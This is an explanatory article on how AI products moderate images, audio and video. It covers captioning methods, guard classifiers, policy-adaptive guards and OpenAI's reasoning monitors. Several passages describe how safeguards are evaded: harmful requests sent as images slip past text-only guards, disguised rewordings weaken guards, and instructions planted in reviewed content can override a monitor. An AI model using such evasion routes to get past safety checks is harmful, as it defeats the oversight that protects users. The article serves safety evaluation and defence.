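A transcript of "I'm fine" is the same whether the speaker is laughing or sobbing. Transcripts also leave out most sounds other than speech. OpenAI noted that GPT-4o could produce background noise and sound effects that a transcript would not capture.

OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse requests for copyrighted material and updated some of its text filters to work on spoken conversations. Those filters could in principle recognise song lyrics, but not a hummed melody, which has no words. OpenAI therefore built separate filters to detect and block output containing music. During the limited first trial of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, it also instructed the model not to sing at all.

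Transcripts can limit what tests detect as well as what filters detect. When OpenAI evaluated GPT-Live with real users' recordings, it transcribed the audio before generating and grading the model's response. If the model worked from those transcripts, the test could not have shown how it reacts to the sound of a user sobbing.

A photograph of a wound or a hate symbol usually contains no writing, so OCR returns nothing for the filter to score. The same is true of the pictures OpenAI substituted for words when it trained GPT-4V, such as a knife for "kill".

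A caption recovers some of this, but the filter also has to read the caption and the user's words together. Take the earlier example of a photo from a rooftop and a request for encouragement to leave for "a new world". If s(x) is the score for a text x, a system could calculate either of these:

separate: max( s(request), s(caption) )

joint: s(request + caption)

The separate version will probably pass the request, since each part is harmless by itself. The joint version might catch it, but only if the caption mentions the height. A caption that said only "a street with parked cars" would be accurate but wouldn't help the filter catch the request.

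### Captioning a picture before a second answer

Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Closed, Safety On*, tried to get around this problem by letting the user's question guide the caption. Their method, ECSO, relies on the refusals a model has already learned from text, so it needs no separate filter and no extra training. One model performs all four steps:

1. It answers the user's question about the picture as usual.
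2. It rereads the question and its answer, and judges whether the answer is harmful. If it finds no harm, the user gets the answer.
3. If it finds harm, it describes the picture with the question in view.
4. It answers the question again from the description, without the picture, under an instruction to be harmless and ethical.

A request therefore takes two calls to the model if the first answer seems safe and four if it doesn't.

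Two observations led to this design. Gou and colleagues gave five open models 1,110 malicious questions, each with a harmless picture that wasn't needed for the answer. Four of the five gave harmless answers only about 20% of the time with the picture, but nearly always without it. The models were also much better at recognizing unsafe answers than at avoiding them. LLaVA 1.5 sorted 1,000 of its own answers into safe and unsafe with over 95% accuracy, with or without the picture.

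On MM-SafetyBench, where most of the harmful content is in the images, ECSO made LLaVA 1.5 considerably safer:

| Kind of image | Harmless answers with ECSO | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Generated picture | 95.4% | 10.4 |
| Written words | 90.3% | 42.2 |
| Generated picture with written words | 86.4% | 37.6 |

These averages cover only eight of the benchmark's 13 kinds of harm. Gou and colleagues left out the other five because even text-only models handled them badly, and ECSO relies solely on a text model's refusals.

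Removing the picture, which Gou and colleagues regard as the key to the method, may also explain only part of the gain. On the 1,110 malicious questions, ECSO raised LLaVA's share of harmless answers by 71.3 points, to 91.8%. When the researchers left the picture in place for the final answer, the share was still 85.6%, so most of the gain there seems to come from the second attempt, the caption and the instruction to be ethical. Removing the picture mattered more on MM-SafetyBench.

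False alarms were rare and had fairly minor effects. Depending on the model and the test, step 2 wrongly flagged between 0% and 4.59% of answers to ordinary questions as harmful. Those users still got an answer based on the caption, though its quality depended on what the caption included. In one example, a user asked about the positions of two elephants. A caption written for that question gave their positions and led to a correct answer, while a general caption left them out and led to a wrong one.

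### Filtering a picture before it exists

A request for a new picture is often already text, so a company can apply its text filters without converting it. The filters then have to predict from the words what the picture will show.

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes several text checks in addition to ChatGPT's own refusals. A moderation classifier checked the messages between ChatGPT and the user, and OpenAI kept lists of blocked terms, including the names of some public figures. A word list is crude, but a company can add a name to it without retraining a model.

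ChatGPT also rewrote prompts to fit OpenAI's rules. It removed the names of public figures, described branded objects in generic terms and added details about people the user had left vague. A request for Kim Jong-un playing the ukulele on a beach in Hawaii became a request for "a political leader" doing the same. The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for generative image AI* reports that ChatGPT also first translated prompts in other languages into English. This probably made the English word lists more useful, though a mistranslation could change the picture.

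Rewriting a prompt gives the user a picture where blocking it would give them none, but it can change what they asked for. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked for tiny potato kings, and the rewritten prompt added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles. Using a second model to rewrite the prompts again improved compliance with OpenAI's guidelines on describing people, raising the score on an internal scale from 64.0 to as much as 77.1. OpenAI launched without the second model after weighing delay, performance and user experience.

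Removing a name doesn't always remove the person, either. An early version of DALL·E 3 sometimes drew public figures whom the prompt didn't name. OpenAI therefore added a check on the finished image, and tested the full set of safeguards with 500 prompts from its early trial that were likely to produce public figures:

| Outcome | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT refused | 33.8% |
| The image component refused | 29.0% |
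| Picture without a public figure | 36.5% |
| Picture with a public figure | about 0.7% |

ChatGPT refused about a third of the prompts. The image component, which included the check on the finished picture, then stopped nearly half of the rest.

A prompt is an unreliable guide to the picture for two reasons. Innocent words can describe a forbidden picture without naming what it shows, which OpenAI cited as a weakness of input classifiers and a reason for having several layers. The model can also add something that nobody asked for. An early version of DALL·E 3 sometimes drew a suggestive image when asked for somebody enjoying a leisurely picnic in the park, a prompt that no reasonable text filter would block.

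Text filters can also flag prompts that produce safe pictures. When OpenAI built a classifier for sexual images, it first labelled each training picture by whether a text filter had flagged the prompt, and many labels were wrong for this reason. OpenAI then relabelled the data with the help of a Microsoft tool that examined the pictures themselves. On one test, the classifier's false alarm rate fell from 16.9% to 9.6%, while it caught almost the same share of sexual images.

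Despite these weaknesses, OpenAI still put text classifiers in front of the generator for ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026.

### A text guard without a converter

Converting pictures and speech to text helps only if the product does it. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) measures what happens when a product accepts pictures but its guard, a classifier placed in front of the model, receives only typed text.

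The test used 100 plainly worded harmful requests, each sent once as text and once as an image of the same words with a fixed, harmless sentence in the text box. WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 read only text, while GuardReasoner-VL also reads images. If a guard classifies a request as unsafe, it returns a standard refusal message and the model never receives the request. Otherwise, the request goes to the model unchanged.

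The researchers repeated the test with ordinary harmless requests and with harmless requests chosen because they sound risky. The table gives the number blocked out of 100:

| | WildGuard | Llama Guard 3 | GuardReasoner-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, as text | 100 | 81 | 99 |
| Harmful, as an image | 0 | 0 | 99 |
| Harmless but risky-sounding, as text | 78 | 10 | 76 |
| Harmless but risky-sounding, as an image | 0 | 0 | 81 |
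| Ordinary harmless, as text | 13 | 1 | 14 |
| Ordinary harmless, as an image | 0 | 0 | 11 |

The text-only guards blocked none of the 300 image requests because the test software removed the picture before calling them, leaving only the fixed sentence to judge. Better training on harmful text would not change that result. If the guards had merely been bad at reading pictures, they would probably also have blocked some of the harmless requests.

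GuardReasoner-VL closed the gap, but it also blocked about four in five of the harmless requests that sounded risky. It blocked nearly as many when the same requests were given as text, so the pictures were not the main reason for the blocking.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues do not extend their finding to products that run OCR before a text guard, as OpenAI did with GPT-4V. OCR would probably have recovered most of these requests because the images contained only plain writing, but it would do much less for a photograph.

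### Which part of the system refused

A product with a text-only guard can still look safe in such a test. With a text-only guard in front of the open model InternVL3-8B, the system refused 91 out of 100 harmful requests sent as images. It refused all 100 when GuardReasoner-VL was used instead. Those totals alone could make the two guards seem almost equally good.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues separated the refusals by source. A guard's standard message is always the same, so they could count its blocks exactly, and they used another model to identify refusals that the target model had written itself. They then calculated the guard's share:

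guard's share = guard blocks / (guard blocks + model refusals)

The text-only guard's share was 0 / (0 + 91), or 0%, and the multimodal guard's was 99 / (99 + 1), or 99%. The count of zero blocks is exact, but the count of model refusals varies somewhat, since InternVL3-8B refused only 75 times on the same images with no guard.

InternVL3-8B's own training had covered for the missing guard. Pixtral-12B, an open model that refuses far less, shows what happens otherwise. The table gives the number of harmful answers per 100 requests:

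| Model and form of request | No guard | WildGuard | Llama Guard 3 | GuardReasoner-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B, text | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| InternVL3-8B, image | 8 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| Pixtral-12B, text | 45 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Pixtral-12B, image | 60 | 59 | 61 | 2 |

If a company tested WildGuard with InternVL3-8B and later switched to Pixtral-12B, harmful answers to the image requests would rise from 7 to 59 with the same guard in place.

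The guard's share of refusals can also overstate its contribution to safety. WildGuard blocked all 100 text requests whether it was placed in front of InternVL3-8B or Pixtral-12B, so its share was 100% both times. Without it, InternVL3-8B gave only five harmful answers, while Pixtral-12B gave 45. Because the guard acts first, its share includes refusals that the model would have made anyway. Zhang, Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the share counts refusals, not harm prevented. To credit a guard with a system's safety, an evaluator also has to run the system without the guard and compare the harmful answers separately for each modality.

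The other two figures in the study's title come from requests that the researchers had reworded to disguise them, as an attacker might. WildGuard read the disguised text, as it would in a real product, and blocked 28 to 30 requests out of 100. The models refused another 34 to 44, so the guard's share of the stopped requests was 41% to 45%. The researchers then gave the guard the original wording while the models still received the disguised version. The guard blocked 98, its share rose to 99%, and harmful answers fell to 1%.

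No deployed guard has the original wording of a request, but an evaluator can give it to the guard by accident. The researchers found that a widely used benchmark stores the plain request next to the version meant for the model. They audited the benchmark and four other published test programs and found no published result that this mistake had inflated. But the mistake can have a large effect, since WildGuard reduced harmful answers by 9 to 20 points when it read what the attacker sent and by 38 to 59 points when it read the original. The researchers registered two predictions about the guard's share before testing them on 20 further sets of results, and both held.

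ECSO depended on the original wording even more. On the same two models, with disguised requests and an unrelated picture attached, it reduced harmful answers by 8 to 38 points when its internal steps used the original wording. When those steps used the disguised text, the effect ranged from a 7-point reduction to a 4-point increase, and no change was statistically significant.

The original wording made a significant difference by itself only in ECSO's last step, where the model answers again without the picture. The researchers had expected it to help ECSO recognise harmful answers. In the last step, the model received the plain question instead of the disguised one and refused it. ECSO's gains on MM-SafetyBench may still hold for openly worded requests, but they are weak evidence that captioning protects against people who disguise their requests.

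## Classifiers that read images, sound and video directly

A classifier that reads a picture or recording directly can use details that a caption or transcript leaves out, such as the height of a rooftop or the sound of sobbing. Developers can build one by adding a small scoring layer to an encoder, or by fine-tuning a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) to classify content. They can also build a classifier into the model that answers the user.

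### A scoring layer on an encoder

An encoder turns a picture into vectors, just as it does when a multimodal model reads one. For a classifier, the system combines these into a single vector v that summarises the whole picture. The scoring layer stores a list of weights w and a constant b for each category of harm, and calculates

t = w · v + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The first line multiplies each number in v by its weight and adds up the results. The second turns the total into a score between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability of a violation. A total of −3 becomes 0.05, a total of 0 becomes 0.5, and a total of 1.5 becomes 0.82. Each category has its own weights, so a picture can score highly for both violence and sexual content. With an audio encoder, v can reflect gunshots or a threatening tone as well as words.

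A developer can leave the encoder unchanged and train only the scoring layer's weights, which takes relatively few examples and little computing. But the scoring layer can use only the information in v. If the encoder learned from short captions, v may show that a man is holding a flag but omit the small symbol on it. A new rule also needs new labelled examples and another set of weights.

### A guard model that answers with a verdict

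A guard model receives the picture, any text that came with it and usually a description of the rules. It writes its verdict in words, such as "unsafe" followed by a category. To get a probability, the developer looks at the scores the model gives to possible first tokens of its verdict.

Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, describe a small guard that works this way. It has 3 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The operator asks a question such as "Does this content promote violence?" and the software reads the model's scores for "yes" and "no", here called z:

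s = e^(z_yes) / (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no))

If "yes" scores 2.0 and "no" scores 0.5, s is 0.82. Since s depends only on the difference of 1.5, the calculation is the same as the scoring layer's, except that the language model supplies the total. The system flags anything with s above 0.5.

The method also works with more than two labels. He et al. use it to give each of four labels, from allow to refuse, a probability. Some guards write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, which takes longer.

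### A classifier inside the main model

SafeLLaVA and SafeQwen2.5-VL, from the South Korean research institute ETRI, classify a picture while answering questions about it. According to *GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), each contains a lightweight classifier, called a Visual Guard Module, that assesses the picture against 20 safety categories. A module like this can work much like a scoring layer, by turning the model's own vectors for the picture into a probability for each category.

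The extra check should take little compute, since the model has to encode the picture anyway. But the two safeguards are less independent. If the encoder misses a weapon in the background, the module and the main model are both likely to miss it. A company that switches to a new main model may also have to retrain the module, whereas it could keep a separate guard.

### Judging the picture and the words together

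A company could score the picture and the text separately and then combine the scores, but some simple cases make this impossible. Suppose a user sends a photo of either a peanut bar or a glass of wine. The message is either "I'm allergic to nuts, can I have this?" or "I'm driving in ten minutes, can I have this?" The peanut bar is dangerous with the first message and the wine with the second, while the other two combinations are fine. A system that adds a picture score to a message score would need all of the following:

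peanut + allergy > threshold

wine + driving > threshold

peanut + driving < threshold

wine + allergy < threshold

The first two lines add up to more than twice the threshold, and the last two add up to less. Both totals contain the same four scores, so no set of scores can work. Taking the higher of the two scores fails too, because any score high enough to flag a dangerous combination would also flag a harmless one.

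A vision-language model can learn these cases because its layers mix information from the picture and the words before it produces a classification, but it needs suitable training examples. When Calvi and colleagues labelled combinations of images and text for Shieldstral, they counted a combination as unsafe if either part was unsafe. A model can't learn from those labels that two harmless parts may be dangerous together.

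He and colleagues train on groups of related cases, such as the four about the lifting sling. The training compares the correct placement of the single "dangerous" label with the three wrong ones. A model that becomes more likely to label every case "dangerous" does no better on this comparison, because the change affects all four placements equally.

Video adds further combinations. *OMNIGUARD* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a video of a police patrol paired with the question "How to overcome obstacles". On its own, the question sounds like a request for motivation, but the video suggests that the obstacles are the police.

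### Collecting and labelling examples

OpenAI trained omni-moderation, the free classifier it offers to developers, on a mixture of anonymised real-world data, expert labels and synthetic examples. It also used active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose which examples people label next, often those that are hardest for it to classify. To reduce bias, OpenAI filled in templates such as "[subject] is selfish" with either a demographic group or an object. The sentence is hateful if the subject is an ethnic group but harmless if it is a blanket, so the classifier can't rely on the insult alone to identify hate.

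Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) had human experts give each picture a safety rating, a category and a written reason for LlavaGuard, a family of image guards. More recent projects often use models to label the data. In *ProGuard*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) had three models assign a harm category to each unsafe example and kept the examples on which at least two agreed, about 93% of them. People agreed with the majority label in more than 90% of a sample of 300. Voting removes many mistakes that only one model makes, but three models with similar training may well misread a symbol in the same way.

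Harmful pictures are harder to obtain than harmful text. A language model can rewrite a harmless sentence as a threat, but Calvi and colleagues had no equivalent way to produce unsafe images. Only 4.5 million of Shieldstral's 54.1 million training examples include images. The researchers took many of the safe examples from ordinary photo collections and varied the questions instead of the pictures, using about 2,000 wordings. About 30% of these were reversed, as in "Is this image safe from violence?", so the model couldn't learn to answer "yes" whenever it saw blood.

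### Moving the threshold

Suppose a company bans graphic violence and its classifier scores ten pictures. Four break the rule, and they score 0.95, 0.85, 0.65 and 0.35. The six permissible pictures include a still from a war film at 0.55, a boxing match at 0.45 and an operation at 0.40, while the rest score 0.20 or less. The results depend on the threshold:

| Threshold | Violations caught | Permissible pictures flagged | Recall | Precision | F1 |
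|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 of 4 | 0 | 50% | 100% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 3 of 4 | 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.3 | 4 of 4 | 3 | 100% | 57% | 73% |

The last column combines precision and recall in a single number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is highest at a threshold of 0.5, but a company whose reviewers check every flag may prefer 0.3, and one that suspends accounts automatically may prefer 0.8.

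No threshold can catch the violation that scored 0.35 and still pass the operation that scored 0.40, so only a better classifier can get both right. Shieldstral's results on a test with written examples and unfamiliar rules show the difference. Trained only on public data, it had a precision of 90.8% and a recall of 46.0%. After the researchers added generated examples, precision fell to 75.9% and recall rose to 95.0%, much as if they had lowered the threshold. They then blended differently trained versions of the model and got 92.0% precision and 85.7% recall, both higher than with public data alone.

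A score of 0.82 means an 82% chance of a violation only if the classifier is calibrated, so that about 82% of the items with this score break the rule. *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, described omni-moderation's scores as calibrated and said they would be consistent across future models. But OpenAI warns in its current guide that policies based on the scores may need recalibration as it upgrades the model.

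The guide also shows why a company needs its own policy. In OpenAI's example, a frame from a war film scores more than 0.8 for violence. That score may be accurate, but a film site would probably still want to show the picture. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals rather than automatic decisions to block.

### The main systems

Several of the best-known image classifiers date from 2024, but developers still use them or compare newer systems with them.

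| System | Reads | Rules | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI omni-moderation (2024) | Text and images | 13 fixed categories, six of them for images | Not disclosed |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision (2024) | Conversations with images | Standard list from MLCommons | 11 billion |
| LlavaGuard (2024) | Images | Adjustable policy | 0.5 to 7 billion |
| ShieldGemma 2 (2025) | Images | Adjustable policy | 4 billion |
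| Llama Guard 4 (2025) | Text and images | Standard list from MLCommons | 12 billion |
| Azure AI Content Safety | Text and images | Severity level for each category | Not disclosed |

OpenAI built its omni-moderation classifier on GPT-4o, according to *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024). The classifier scores images in six categories, which cover self-harm, sexual content and violence. If a developer sends only a picture, the other categories return 0, so a picture of a swastika would get 0 for hate. The classifier doesn't accept audio.

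OpenAI's published results for the classifier are from its launch and cover only text. They use the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance across all thresholds and is 1 for a perfect classifier. Scores ranged from 0.950 for sexual content to 0.637 for threatening harassment.

Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety scores content by severity, which differs from probability. A clear photo of one child shoving another is almost certainly violent but not very severe. Researchers have used different versions of the scale. *Aetheria* (2025), a study of a moderation system built from several cooperating models, uses levels 0, 2, 4 and 6 and counts anything at 2 or above as harmful, the strictest of the three useful thresholds. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a safety test for Southeast Asian languages, uses whole numbers from 0 to 7 and converts them to a scale from 0 to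 1 for comparison with OpenAI's scores. The converted scores still measure severity while OpenAI's measure confidence, so the same threshold means different things for the two services.

Chi, Karn and colleagues (2024) at Meta made Llama Guard 3 Vision to check conversations about images, including the user's prompt and the model's written reply. When Zhu, Wen and colleagues gave it pictures without a conversation, it classified every one as safe. It caught no violations, so its F1 was 0 on all three benchmarks, but its accuracy ranged from 55.8% to 75.0% because most of the test pictures were safe.

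### Results from 2026

Zhu, Liu and colleagues tested its successor, Llama Guard 4, alongside the built-in modules and two guards that reason before answering. Their F1 scores were:

| | LlavaGuard test (images) | UnsafeBench (images) | VLGuard (images) | SPA-VL (images and text) | HoliSafe (images and text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 3.9% | 18.3% | 40.7% | 48.6% | 36.5% |
| SafeLLaVA | 59.3% | 54.7% | 68.8% | 36.9% | 64.9% |
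| SafeQwen2.5-VL | 64.9% | 55.7% | 74.2% | 48.6% | 66.0% |
| GuardReasoner-VL 7B | 70.1% | 76.0% | 77.9% | 77.4% | 74.4% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni 7B | 71.1% | 81.7% | 75.2% | 99.6% | 92.6% |

The models with built-in modules did much better than Llama Guard 4 on pictures alone. On SPA-VL, where the text matters too, SafeQwen2.5-VL only matched it and SafeLLaVA did worse. One would expect this from modules that judge the picture. They did better on HoliSafe, but the modules' creators made that test.

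The researchers built GuardReasoner-Omni themselves and included material from SPA-VL in its training data, which may partly explain the 99.6%. SPA-VL also supplies nearly half of the examples in the model's reported image average of 92.4%. If all five tests counted equally, the average would be about 84%.

In the comparison by Calvi and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter version of LlavaGuard still had the highest F1 on LlavaGuard's own test, at 81.4%, although some of the test images were unavailable. Shieldstral led on the other two image tests and had the best overall result, 83.8%, against 77.6% for OmniGuard. In *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026), Google's ShieldGemma 2 scored 47.3% on UnsafeBench and Llama Guard 4 scored 7.1%. None of these three comparisons included omni-moderation or Azure AI Content Safety.

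Scores from different studies are hard to compare. Song and colleagues measured GuardReasoner-VL 7B at 38.9% on UnsafeBench, about half of the 76.0% in the table. Llama Guard 4 scored 3.9% on the LlavaGuard test in the table but 55.0% in Yu and colleagues' study, and its two scores on ToxicChat, a text-only test, are 43.7% and 91.2%. The studies may have given the models different instructions or calculated F1 differently. Comparisons within one study are more reliable, though researchers are likely to set up their own guard better than anyone else's.

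A general-purpose model can outperform specialised guards. In *Omni-UBench* (2026), MiMo-V2.5 had the highest overall score, 91.9, while the best specialised guard, OmniGuard-7B, scored 86.0. The overall score also reflects how a model treats harmless material. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B scored 80.3 for safety but only 32.3 overall, because it flagged so many harmless requests.

### Sound and video

Most of the image guards above don't accept video. To test them on video, Zhu, Liu and colleagues took 16 evenly spaced frames from each one and flagged the video if the guard flagged any frame. This catches a weapon that appears only briefly, if it is in one of the sampled frames, but it also increases false alarms. If a guard wrongly flags 1% of harmless frames and its mistakes are independent, it will wrongly flag 1 − 0.99^16, or about 15%, of harmless videos. Frames from the same video look alike, so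 the real figure would probably be lower. Checking frames one at a time also ignores their order, which may be what makes a series of ordinary actions dangerous.

Guards that accept sound do very well on some tests and badly on others. GuardReasoner-Omni 7B scored 99.95% on Jailbreak-AudioBench but 45.4% on MuTox, a collection of toxic and harmless speech in many languages. Similarly, OmniGuard-7B scored 87.8% on written prompts read aloud by a computer voice but 43.7% on the English part of MuTox, so synthetic speech may again be the easier test.

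Some of a guard model's training carries over between modalities. Zhu, Wen and colleagues trained a version of OmniGuard without still images, and it scored 76.8% on the image tests. Versions trained with images but without another modality averaged 78.3%. The small difference is encouraging for developers who have few harmful images to train on, although the version without still images had trained on video.

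### Why a classifier fails under another company's rules

A training label reflects both what a picture shows and what the labeling policy allows, and the classifier learns the two together. If its training data always marked nudity as unsafe, it may keep flagging nudity for a medical school that needs anatomical pictures. A different list of harms can also sort the same material into different categories, or include a harm that the first list left out.

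Yu and colleagues measured how often guard models assigned unsafe content to the right category. Llama Guard 4 was right 69.9% of the time on text with OpenAI's categories, 25.3% on text with those of Aegis 2.0, another safety dataset, and 7.1% on images with LlavaGuard's categories. The accuracy of Yu and colleagues' own ProGuard-7B fell from 76.0% on images with its own categories to 29.9% with LlavaGuard's, so newer training had reduced the problem but not solved it.

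A wrong category name may not matter if the guard still blocks the right pictures. Song and colleagues therefore tested whether guards change their decisions when the policy changes. Their test has 2,000 cases made from 265 pictures, and nearly every picture is allowed under some policies and forbidden under others. To label the cases, three models answered factual questions about each picture, such as whether it showed nudity or a medical setting, and fixed rules turned the answers into labels for each policy.

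The researchers paired cases in which the same picture had opposite labels, and gave credit only if the guard got both right. A guard that ignores the policy always gets exactly one of the two right, so its accuracy on these pairs is 50% but its score is 0.

| | Accuracy | F1 | Both decisions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4% | 19.6% | 1.6% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 50.8% | 36.1% | 4.5% |
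| GuardReasoner-VL 7B | 51.6% | 57.9% | 10.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3% | 39.8% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 57.8% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2% | 70.6% | 50.6% |
| PolicyShiftGuard 7B | 78.1% | 76.9% | 72.1% |

The last column shows that the older guards hardly responded to the policy at all. ShieldGemma 2 is designed to accept different policies, yet it got both decisions right only 4.5% of the time. F1 can hide this weakness, because if half the cases are violations, a guard that blocks everything gets an F1 of 67%, which is higher than GPT-5.4's.

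### Guards that adapt to a given policy

PolicyShiftGuard is Song and colleagues' attempt to fix this. It started as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an ordinary vision-language model that got both decisions right 4.8% of the time. The researchers first trained it to read a set of seven policies and name the one that a picture broke. They shuffled the order and names of the policies so that the model had to read them. Then they gave it the same picture under a policy that blocks it and one that allows it, and added a penalty to the training:

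penalty = max(0, m − (s_block − s_allow))

Here, s_block and s_allow are the model's scores for "unsafe" under the two policies, and m is the target gap between them. The penalty is zero once s_block exceeds s_allow by at least m. Because the picture is the same under both policies, the model can create this gap only by using the policy. Without the penalty, F1 fell from 76.9% to 59.2%, even though the model had trained on similar examples.

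Classifiers still do worse on unfamiliar policies. PolicyShiftGuard's F1 was 86.8% on the kinds of policy it was trained on and 67.0% on new ones. People scored 89.1% and 91.1% respectively, so the new policies were not inherently more difficult.

Calvi and colleagues used a similar idea for Shieldstral, pairing the same content with different questions. A violent text might come with a question about violence, where the answer is "yes", and one about kidnapping, where the answer is "no". On rules excluded from its training, Shieldstral reached an F1 of 91.3%. GPT-OSS-Safeguard, a much larger model that reasons before answering, reached 94.1%. The test examples were all text, so they don't show that Shieldstral can apply an unfamiliar rule to a picture. An operator with a dozen separate rules may also have to ask a dozen questions about each item.

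Other developers have taken the same approach. *SingGuard* (2026) trains a guard on content whose label changes with the active rules, and the guard can either answer at once or work through the rules one by one. In their training cases, He and colleagues also replaced individual rules. Their guard scored 70.2% on their test of rule changes, compared with 17.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model about twice its size.

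Real policies may be harder to follow than the ones in these tests. Song and colleagues used policies that were mostly in English and clearly structured, while a company's rules may run to many pages and refer to local law.

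## Monitors that reason from a written policy

A safety reasoning model receives a company's written rules and the content to judge. It works out how the rules apply, writes down its reasoning and gives a verdict. A fixed classifier is not given the rules. It learns what items labelled unsafe have in common from thousands of examples that people labelled by applying the rules. If a company that bans pictures of weapons decides to allow museum exhibits, it has to relabel examples and retrain a fixed classifier, but with a safety reasoning model it can add a sentence to the policy and test the change straight away.

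OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models of this kind that anyone can download. They are versions of Safety Reasoner, a tool OpenAI uses in its own products. These models accept only text, while the monitor in ChatGPT's image generator also accepts images. But the gpt-oss-safeguard documentation covers much that OpenAI's system cards leave out.

### Writing rules for a model to read

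OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), written with ROOST, an organisation that makes open safety tools, recommends that a policy have four parts: instructions for the model, definitions of key terms, criteria for what breaks the rule and what doesn't, and a few examples close to the boundary. For a rule against illegal gun sales, the examples might include a collector who asks what an antique rifle is worth and another who offers to sell one without paperwork. The guide warns against words like "generally" and "usually" and tells policy writers to state which rule takes precedence when two conflict.

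The models can handle a policy of about 10,000 tokens, but early testing suggested that 400 to 600 tokens works best. Putting several policies in one prompt causes small but meaningful losses in accuracy. A company with a long rulebook therefore has to shorten its rules, accept more mistakes or check each item several times.

### Training and accuracy

OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by having it label content under a policy and rewarding it when its labels matched those of human experts. A new policy doesn't require more training, but more training can still help, and OpenAI has continued to train the image monitor as it collected feedback.

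In a test described in OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), each of the open models received several policies at once. OpenAI counted a model's answer as correct only if the verdict was right under every policy.

| | General model | Safeguard version |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 43.6% |

Safety Reasoner scored 52.2% on the same test, and GPT-5 Thinking scored 43.2%. These scores understate accuracy on individual policies, because a model that judged each of ten policies correctly 93% of the time, with independent mistakes, would get all ten right only 48% of the time. The scores are more useful for comparing models. OpenAI made the safeguard models from the general gpt-oss models, so training on policies added 11 to 14 points. That was enough for the smaller safeguard model to match GPT-5 Thinking, a far larger general model.

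The advantage mostly disappeared on public tests. On ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot queries, the two safeguard models scored 79.3% and 79.9% F1, slightly below GPT-5 Thinking's 81.0%. In text-only tests by Yu and colleagues, the smaller safeguard model averaged 89.2% on users' prompts, close to the best open guard, but 73.3% on chatbots' answers, where the best guard scored 84.4%.

OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard. A company with a stable rule and plenty of labelled data may therefore have little reason to switch. A reasoning monitor is easier to justify when a harm is new, the rule needs careful interpretation or examples are scarce.

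OpenAI warns that the model's written reasoning can contain invented material, including rules that are not in the policy. The reasoning may give a moderator a useful hint about why the model flagged something, but it is not a reliable record of the decision.

The content under review might also contain instructions aimed at the monitor. OpenAI tested how well the models kept to their standing instructions when a user's message tried to override them. The larger safeguard model did so 72.8% of the time and the smaller one 51.2%, each worse than the general model it came from. The test used the models as chatbots, which is not their intended use. But a moderation system also puts the policy in the standing instructions and the content in the user's message, so the same weakness could affect moderation.

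### From GPT-4o to ChatGPT Images 2.5

When OpenAI launched GPT-4o's image generation in March 2025, a reasoning monitor examined only the finished picture, while ordinary text and image classifiers checked the prompt. By October 2025, Safety Reasoner was evaluating outputs step by step in both image generation and the video generator Sora 2, so the system could block unsafe ones in real time.

For ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026, OpenAI had the monitor check every text and image input to the generator as well as the output. The monitor could now stop a request before the generator drew anything. At GPT-4o's launch, only the chat model and the ordinary classifiers could do that. In instant mode, the image check alone caught 87.3% of the policy-breaking pictures in OpenAI's test. OpenAI had also changed its safeguard evaluations to put less weight on whether a picture matched a forbidden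 category and more on whether it could do real harm.

OpenAI changed its description again in September, saying that the monitor for Images 2.5 reasons about both the policy and the intent behind a prompt. That should help with edits such as the fake arrest at the barbecue. OpenAI hasn't published a comparison of the successive monitors on the same pictures, so it isn't clear how much each change helped.

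OpenAI often launches products with strict written policies and a lot of compute for careful checks, then adjusts the policies as it learns what users do. In some launches, which OpenAI does not name, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total compute.

### Three open guards that reason about pictures and sound

Researchers outside OpenAI have trained reasoning guards for more kinds of input and described their methods in detail. For OmniGuard, Zhu, Wen and colleagues collected more than 210,000 examples of text, images, video and audio. They gave each example and its correct label to a large model, which wrote an explanation of the label. They then trained OmniGuard to produce the verdict, the category of harm and the explanation.

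Zhu, Liu and colleagues began training GuardReasoner-Omni in much the same way, with 181,000 examples and explanations from larger models. They then added a round of reinforcement learning on hard cases, which they defined as those the guard got right only some of the time. The guard wrote several answers for each case, and the training favoured those that scored above the group's average.

An answer contains two verdicts, one on the user's prompt and one on the chatbot's reply, and each correct verdict earns half a point. If both are correct, the guard loses some of its reward for writing too much:

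reward = 1 − β × tanh((L − T) / T)

L is the length of the answer, T is a target length and β sets the largest possible penalty. The penalty applies only when L is greater than T. With an invented target of 150 tokens and a β of 0.2, a correct answer of 300 tokens would earn about 0.85. The penalty does not apply to wrong answers, so the guard can still reason for longer about difficult cases.

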